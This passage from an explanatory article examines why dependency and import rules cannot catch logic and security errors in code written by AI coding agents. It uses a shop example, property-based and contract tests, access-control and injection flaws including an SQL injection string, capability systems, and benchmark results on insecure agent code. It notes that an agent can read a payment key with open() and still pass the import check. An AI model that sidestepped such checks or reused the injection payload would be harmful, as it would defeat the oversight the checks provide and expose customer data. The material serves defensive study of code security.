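The import is legal, and orders calls billing in the intended way. But the last line counts refunded invoices as unpaid. The correct condition is `i.status == "unpaid"`. For an order with three invoices, the two versions give different results:

| Invoice | Status | Agent's version counts | Correct version counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| €40 | paid | €0 | €0 |
| €25 | unpaid | €25 | €25 |
| €60 | refunded | €60 | €0 |
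| **Amount due** | | **€85** | **€25** |

Let *A* be the program with the agent's version, *B* the program with the correct one, and *G* the step that extracts a dependency graph from a program. Both programs contain the same files and the same imports, so

```
G(A) = G(B)
check(G(A)) = check(G(B))     for every check that reads only the graph

A(order) = 85
B(order) = 25
```

Any such check that accepts the correct program must also accept the wrong one. A graph of every function call would not help, because both versions call the same functions. The same is true of every error that leaves the graph unchanged, including a missing check of who owns an order. Logic errors made up about 71% of the failures in the server-building experiment by Dente and colleagues.

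A tool that analyzed the condition itself could distinguish the two versions, but it would still need a specification, a test or a person to establish which one is right, because the code doesn't determine whether a customer owes money on a refunded invoice.

Functional tests have the opposite limitation. They can't distinguish the forbidden version of the unpaid-invoices feature from the clean one, so the shop needs both kinds of check.

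### Tests that catch the wrong amount

The shop's test uses one paid and one unpaid invoice, and both versions of `amount_due` pass it. The team could add a refunded invoice to the test, but somebody would have to think of that case.

With a property-based test, a developer states a property that should hold for all inputs, and a program generates many inputs to look for a counterexample. For the shop, one such property is that refunding a paid invoice doesn't change what the customer owes. With Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, the team could write:

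```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

amount = st.integers(min_value=1)

@given(unpaid=st.lists(amount), paid=amount)
def test_refund_does_not_change_amount_due(unpaid, paid):
    order = order_with_invoices(unpaid=unpaid, paid=[paid])
    before = amount_due(order)
    refund_paid_invoice(order)
    assert amount_due(order) == before
```

The team also has to write two helper functions that create the order and refund its paid invoice. The agent's version fails this test because the refunded amount reappears as a debt. Hypothesis then reduces the failing example to the simplest one it can find, an order with a single paid invoice for the smallest possible amount. The developer still had to think of refunds, but not of the exact combination of invoices that exposes the error.

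The same bug can appear without any edit to orders. If billing had only the statuses "paid" and "unpaid" when the agent wrote `amount_due`, the condition `!= "paid"` was correct until billing introduced refunds. Neither the import graph nor the function's parameters changed.

A contract test can catch this change. The orders team lists the statuses its code can handle, and billing's test suite fails if `invoices` returns any other status. Whoever adds a "refunded" status then has to decide what orders should do with it. A type checker can give a similar warning if the team declares the statuses as a fixed set and the code in orders handles each one explicitly.

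These tests are reliable only if whoever writes them understands the rules being tested. An agent that misreads the refund policy may write the wrong condition and then a test that expects €85. To reduce this risk, the team can ask someone who knows the billing rules to check the expected amounts, which doesn't require reading any Python.

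## Why can code that obeys every boundary still be insecure?

Security depends partly on who is using the program and what that person may see or change, and imports don't show this.

### A missing condition

The clean version of the shop's unpaid-invoices feature obeys every dependency rule. Reduced to one function per module, it looks like this:

```python
# web/order_page.py
@login_required
def order_page(customer, order_id):
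    return render(summary.unpaid(order_id))

# orders/summary.py
def unpaid(order_id):
    return api.unpaid_invoices(order_id)

# billing/api.py
def unpaid_invoices(order_id):
    return _tables.find(order_id=order_id, paid=False)
```

Suppose a customer who owns order 1041 changes the number in the page's address to 1042. The login check passes because the customer is logged in. The request goes from web through orders to billing, as the rules require, but billing returns another customer's invoices because none of the three functions checks that the customer owns the order.

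This kind of flaw is called broken access control. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has ranked first since 2021 on the Top 10 list of web security risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at OpenReview, which runs peer review for machine-learning conferences. In November 2025, a flaw in OpenReview's programming interface exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes.

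A structural check can find a forbidden dependency because the import is in the code. In the shop, the fault is a condition that isn't there:

```python
# returns any customer's invoices
_tables.find(order_id=order_id, paid=False)

# returns only this customer's invoices
_tables.find(order_id=order_id, paid=False, customer_id=customer_id)
```

The dependency graph is the same, as with the two versions of `amount_due`. A tool could search for every query without a customer condition, but many of the queries it found would be harmless. For example, the shop's accounts department needs to read every customer's invoices, and another function may already have checked the owner before the query runs. In a program where invoices are shared documents, the shorter line would be correct.

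Duarte and colleagues write the missing policy as a relation, permitted(*u*, *r*), which is true if user *u* may act on resource *r*. This relation is different for each program, so nobody can write a general rule for it in advance. They tested CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used code scanners, on 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source repositories, and neither scanner found any of them. The scanners' authorisation rules check whether each route (an address that the program answers) has a standard guard, but not whether that guard is the right one.

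A language model agent that searched without a set procedure found 3 of the 30. The same model found 19 when the ABSENTIA system made it list every route, work out what each should guarantee, and look for a request that would break that guarantee. A model that reviewed ABSENTIA's reports confirmed only 51% of them, so a team would still have to sort through many doubtful ones.

### Injection, leaked data and weak cryptography

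Other common vulnerabilities can also leave the imports unchanged:

| Vulnerability | Insecure code | Safer code |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | `query(f"... WHERE memo LIKE '%{text}%'")` | `query("... WHERE memo LIKE ?", f"%{text}%")` |
| Leaked data | `return invoice.all_fields()` | `return {"amount": invoice.amount}` |
| Weak cryptography | `hashlib.md5(password)` | `hashlib.scrypt(password, salt=salt, n=2**14, r=8, p=1)` |

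In the injection example, a customer's search text becomes part of the database command. Someone who enters `' OR 1=1 --` makes the condition true for every row and can read all the invoices. The safer code sends the text separately from the command, so the database treats it only as data. The leak happens because the order page needs an amount but receives the whole record, which might include a bank account number. MD5 and scrypt come from the same Python library, but an attacker who steals the stored passwords can test guesses far faster if they were hashed with MD5.

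A program can become insecure without any change to its own code. *An Empirical Study of Tactical Vulnerabilities* (Santos, Tarrit and colleagues, 2019) quotes a report about a bug in PHP 5.3.7's `crypt` function. When used with MD5, the function returned the salt, a value that programs mix into a password, instead of the hashed password, so an attacker might have been able to log in with any password.

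General tools can detect some of these faults better than others. In every program, injection happens when untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation without safe handling, so scanners can trace it with rules written once per language. They can also search for MD5. But only the shop's team knows that a bank account number doesn't belong on the order page.

### Restricting names and restricting authority

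An import rule restricts the names a file may use. It doesn't restrict authority, meaning what the code can actually do when it runs. All the shop's modules run in one process, and the operating system gives permissions to the process, not to individual modules. An agent could therefore write this line in orders:

```python
key = open("shop/billing/payment_key.txt").read()
```

The function `open` is built into Python, so a line that calls it needs no import, and `lint-imports` passes. Code in orders can also access objects that billing holds in memory and connect to any server that the shop can reach, unless other rules forbid the libraries it would need.

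Code that lacks permission to do something can sometimes get code with that permission to do it. The classic example is a compiler at the computing company Tymshare, described in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). The compiler had permission to write any file in a system folder because it stored usage statistics there. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same folder. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing data.

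A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Billing does this when it serves order 1042. The separate database accounts described earlier wouldn't prevent this, because billing is allowed to read every invoice and orders is allowed to call billing.

Hardy's user could pass any file name, and the compiler's permissions determined whether it could open that file. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also called *The Confused Deputy*, show a solution. The program that starts the compiler opens the output file with its own limited permissions, then passes the open file to the compiler. If that program can't open the billing file, it can't pass that file to the compiler.

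### Boundaries that restrict authority

**Object capabilities.** An open file of this kind is a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder permission to use it. In a programming language, an object can do the same job. The shop could use one for a customer's invoices:

```python
# web/order_page.py
@login_required
def order_page(customer, order_id):
    invoices = api.invoices_of(customer)
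    return render(summary.unpaid(order_id, invoices))

# orders/summary.py
def unpaid(order_id, invoices):
    return invoices.unpaid(order_id)
```

The object `invoices` returns only that customer's invoices, so no order number can return another customer's invoice, and the agent working in orders doesn't have to remember to add a check. However, Python doesn't stop code in orders from importing `api` and calling `invoices_of` for another customer. A structural test could reject that call, but it might miss code that deliberately hides it.

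Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that object capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. Capabilities still allow mistakes. For instance, if the orders module held two customers' invoice objects, it could use the wrong one.

The team could use process isolation, running billing as a separate program with its own system account. If only that account has permission to read the payment key file, the operating system will block the orders code from opening it.

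The sandboxes described earlier limit coding agents in a similar way, and *Permission Denied* (2026) measures how such limits affect agents' success and costs. SELinux, a security system for Linux, can let a compiler read a file that the agent may not read. But *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) warns that the compiler's output can contain parts of the protected file. The shop has the same weakness because isolation protects billing's files and memory but not the data that billing returns to orders.

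**Database permissions.** The separate accounts control access to whole tables. PostgreSQL can also control access to individual rows:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
    USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::int);
```

The login code sets `shop.customer_id` at the start of each request. The database then hides other customers' rows from billing, even if a query doesn't filter by customer. This also protects queries that an agent writes later.

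The policy works only if the login code sets the right value every time. An attacker who can inject complete SQL commands may be able to change that value. Billing's database account also must not own the table, because PostgreSQL exempts table owners from the policy by default. The accounts department needs a separate database account with wider access.

### Capability-safe languages for agents

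Some languages can enforce capabilities where Python can't. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use Scala 3 with an experimental feature called capture checking. The type of a function then lists the capabilities it can use. If `f` is a file, the types look like this:

```
String ->{f} Unit     takes text and may use f
String -> Unit        takes text and may use no capabilities
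```

An agent receives secret data in a container called `Classified`. The agent's code can process the contents only with functions that use no capabilities. The code could calculate the length of a secret key, but if it included a function that wrote the key to a file or sent it over the network, the compiler would reject the code before it ran.

Ordinary Scala has features that would let code get around these types, so the agent's code has to use a "safe mode" that forbids them, including unchecked type conversions and runtime reflection. Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the runtime and their library of capabilities, but not the model. The design is meant to stop leaks even if an attacker controls the model completely. In their experiments, agents could write code in this form without a significant loss in task performance.

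*LACUNA* (2026) applies the same kind of type checking to programs with gaps that a model fills. The generated code can use only the capabilities available at the gap. If these don't include network access, the code can't send out the data it reads, even if an attacker has planted instructions in the model's input.

Both systems are designed to control what an agent does with its tools. A team could in principle also write its product in such a language, which would prevent the orders module from accessing billing's payment key. The language wouldn't automatically add the missing customer condition, because billing needs a capability for the invoice table, and that capability also permits a query that returns the wrong customer's rows.

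### Structural rules that improve security

Some structural rules make vulnerabilities less likely by removing opportunities for mistakes. If only the db module may import the database library, the shop's team can enforce safe queries in one place. For example, `connection.query` could accept only commands from a fixed list, with the customer's input sent separately. The import rule keeps an agent from bypassing this protection by opening its own database connection. But if the import rule is the only safeguard, the agent could still send an unsafe command through db.

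Teams can also ban dangerous functions. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to rebuild a Java class that imports data from uploaded archives. Kimi-K3 read the files with a YAML library's default settings, which let an uploader choose which Java classes the program created objects from. Kimi-K3 wrote and ran 33 checks of its own. Its class passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's `SafeConstructor` instead and passed both sets of tests. A linter rule requiring `SafeConstructor` could have caught Kimi-K3's mistake without running an attack.

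*Categorically Unsafe Software*, written by Lord, Cable and Zabierek for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues for eliminating whole classes of defects, such as SQL injection, instead of concentrating on individual ones. Bans can help, but only with functions that somebody has listed. They do little about broken access control, which Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) includes among the recurring errors that cause a disproportionate share of harm. The shop's missing condition doesn't involve a dangerous function, so a ban wouldn't catch it.

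Language models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names. A list of approved outside packages helps because an invented name won't be on it. The team has to apply the list before installation, because installing a Python package can run code from it, and an import check would come too late. The list also can't prevent vulnerabilities in the approved packages.

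### A required authorisation call on every route

The shop's team could write a structural test that fails if any page doesn't call a function named `require_owner`. This would catch the original order page, but it would accept this one:

```python
@login_required
def order_page(customer, order_id):
    require_owner(customer, owner=customer)
    return render(summary.unpaid(order_id))
```

The call compares the customer with the same customer, so it always succeeds.

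Yang and colleagues found a very similar mistake in a popular business-intelligence platform. One of its functions deletes personal access tokens, which let other programs log in. The function first passes a description of the token to a permission library, which checks whether the user may delete it. But the function fills in the token's owner from the user's own account, not from the stored token, so every token appears to belong to whoever makes the request. Anyone who learns a token's identifier can therefore delete the token. When the researchers asked a language model whether deletion was restricted, the model cited this check.

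According to Yang and colleagues, a check must run before the access takes effect, on the same path through the code, and meet four conditions:

- It applies to the logged-in user.
- It concerns the object that the request will access.
- It ends the request if it fails.
- It is strong enough for the operation, so permission to read an invoice doesn't also allow someone to change it.

A simple structural test confirms only that the call exists. FLINT, the tool that Yang and colleagues built, also traces where the values in a check come from and whether the check is on the path to the data. They tested it on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code. FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same language model without the tool flagged 46.7%. But FLINT also flagged 27.2% of the repaired versions, compared with 11.1% for the model alone.

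With path analysis switched off, FLINT missed 12 vulnerable versions that it had previously caught. These contained a valid check in the wrong place, for instance after the data access or on another branch. A test that only looked for a call to the check could have passed them all.

The shop's team can test the behaviour more directly with a functional test that creates two customers, logs in as one and requests the other's order. If the page shows any invoice, the test fails. The team can repeat this automatically for every route that takes an order number, including routes that an agent adds later.

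### How often agents write insecure code

Recent benchmarks run two sets of hidden tests on agents' code, one for the requested feature and one for security. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks in which a model builds the server part of a web application. On its original leaderboard, 62% of the best model's solutions were incorrect or insecure. On average, about half of the correct solutions were insecure.

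*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks that involve changing existing Python programs. Each task comes from a real project where a developer once wrote a vulnerable feature and someone later repaired it. The researchers removed the feature and asked agents to write it again, without describing the vulnerability. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* extends this approach to seven languages and 450 tasks, which range from a single function to a large part of a program.

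| Benchmark | Model and agent | Working solutions | Working and secure solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.4, OpenCode | 93.0% | 28.5% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Claude Fable 5, Claude Code | about 90% | 25.1% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 89.1% | 24.7% |
| The same, with a security reminder | GPT-5.6-Sol, Codex | 87.6% | 46.2% |

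The GPT-5.4 result comes from *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026). In that study, giving agents working attacks on their code and letting them repair it also improved security with every agent and model tested. *SecureVibeBench* (2026), a set of 105 tasks in C and C++, found a similar gap, and 23.8% of the best agent's solutions were both correct and secure.

In one SusVibes task, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a Django password check that gave correct answers but had a subtle security flaw. It returned immediately if an account had no usable password, and the difference in response time could help an attacker find out which usernames exist. A secure version runs a fake password check in that case to avoid this difference.

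In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, the six models tested did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of their solutions both worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control and 0.7% for tasks where the program had to withhold information. Wu and colleagues explain that good programmers include checks such as array limits without being told, whereas a rule about who may see which data has to be specified. A one-sentence reminder to write secure code helped three of the four models that received it, but hardly helped with withholding information.

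Agents that rebuilt a larger part of a program produced at least as many working and secure solutions as agents that filled in a missing function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function may lead an agent to reproduce the original vulnerability.

These percentages don't describe ordinary code, because the researchers chose tasks where vulnerabilities were likely. Models can also memorize the published repairs. *Recall not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that this and other problems had inflated some scores on a security leaderboard, though a large gap remained after corrections. Passing the security tests also doesn't prove that code is secure. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) ran automatically generated attacks on the BaxBench scenarios and flagged more than twice as many solutions as the original tests did.

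Lack of knowledge only partly explains why models write insecure code. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, found that models can recognise a relevant security principle and still fail to apply it.

### Do structural rules make agents' code more secure?

No study seems to have tested whether enforcing module boundaries makes AI-written code more secure. Feiz Deilami's repair experiment enforced dependency rules, but it tested whether they could be built reliably into a repair process, not whether the repaired code was more secure. Other experiments changed written instructions instead. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that models given security requirements for BaxBench tasks wrote code about as secure as they did with a prompt written to match the benchmark's tests. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) varies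 only the agent's context file.

CodeQL and Semgrep missed all 30 access-control vulnerabilities, which is a reason to expect little from rules that only check for a guard. But that result doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities such rules prevent. Some projects may already have used these tools, and any faults the scanners caught would never have become published vulnerabilities.

*Explaining the Contributing Factors for Vulnerability Detection in Machine Learning* (2024) cites two studies of code written by people. One found a strong correlation between vulnerabilities and flawed architectural connections among source files. This doesn't prove that the connections caused the vulnerabilities, since large files that change often may have more of both. The other found that architecture analysis can reveal some security flaws, such as incomplete access control or code that bypasses an interface.

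The share of vulnerabilities that stems from architecture depends on what counts as architectural. Santos and colleagues include any that arise because a standard defence, or "security tactic" (such as authorisation or encryption), is missing, unsuitable or badly implemented. By this definition, they found 223 architectural types of vulnerability in a standard catalogue. They also examined 632 such vulnerabilities in the browser Chromium, the PHP language and the email program Thunderbird. In all three, the most common types were improper input validation and improper access control.

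That definition covers much more than broken module boundaries. In one example, a program records that a visitor has logged in by storing the value 1 in a cookie. The program checks the cookie before it performs a privileged action, so the defence exists, but any visitor can set that value. The shop's missing customer condition would count as architectural too. Even if most vulnerabilities were architectural in this sense, import rules might prevent only a few of them.
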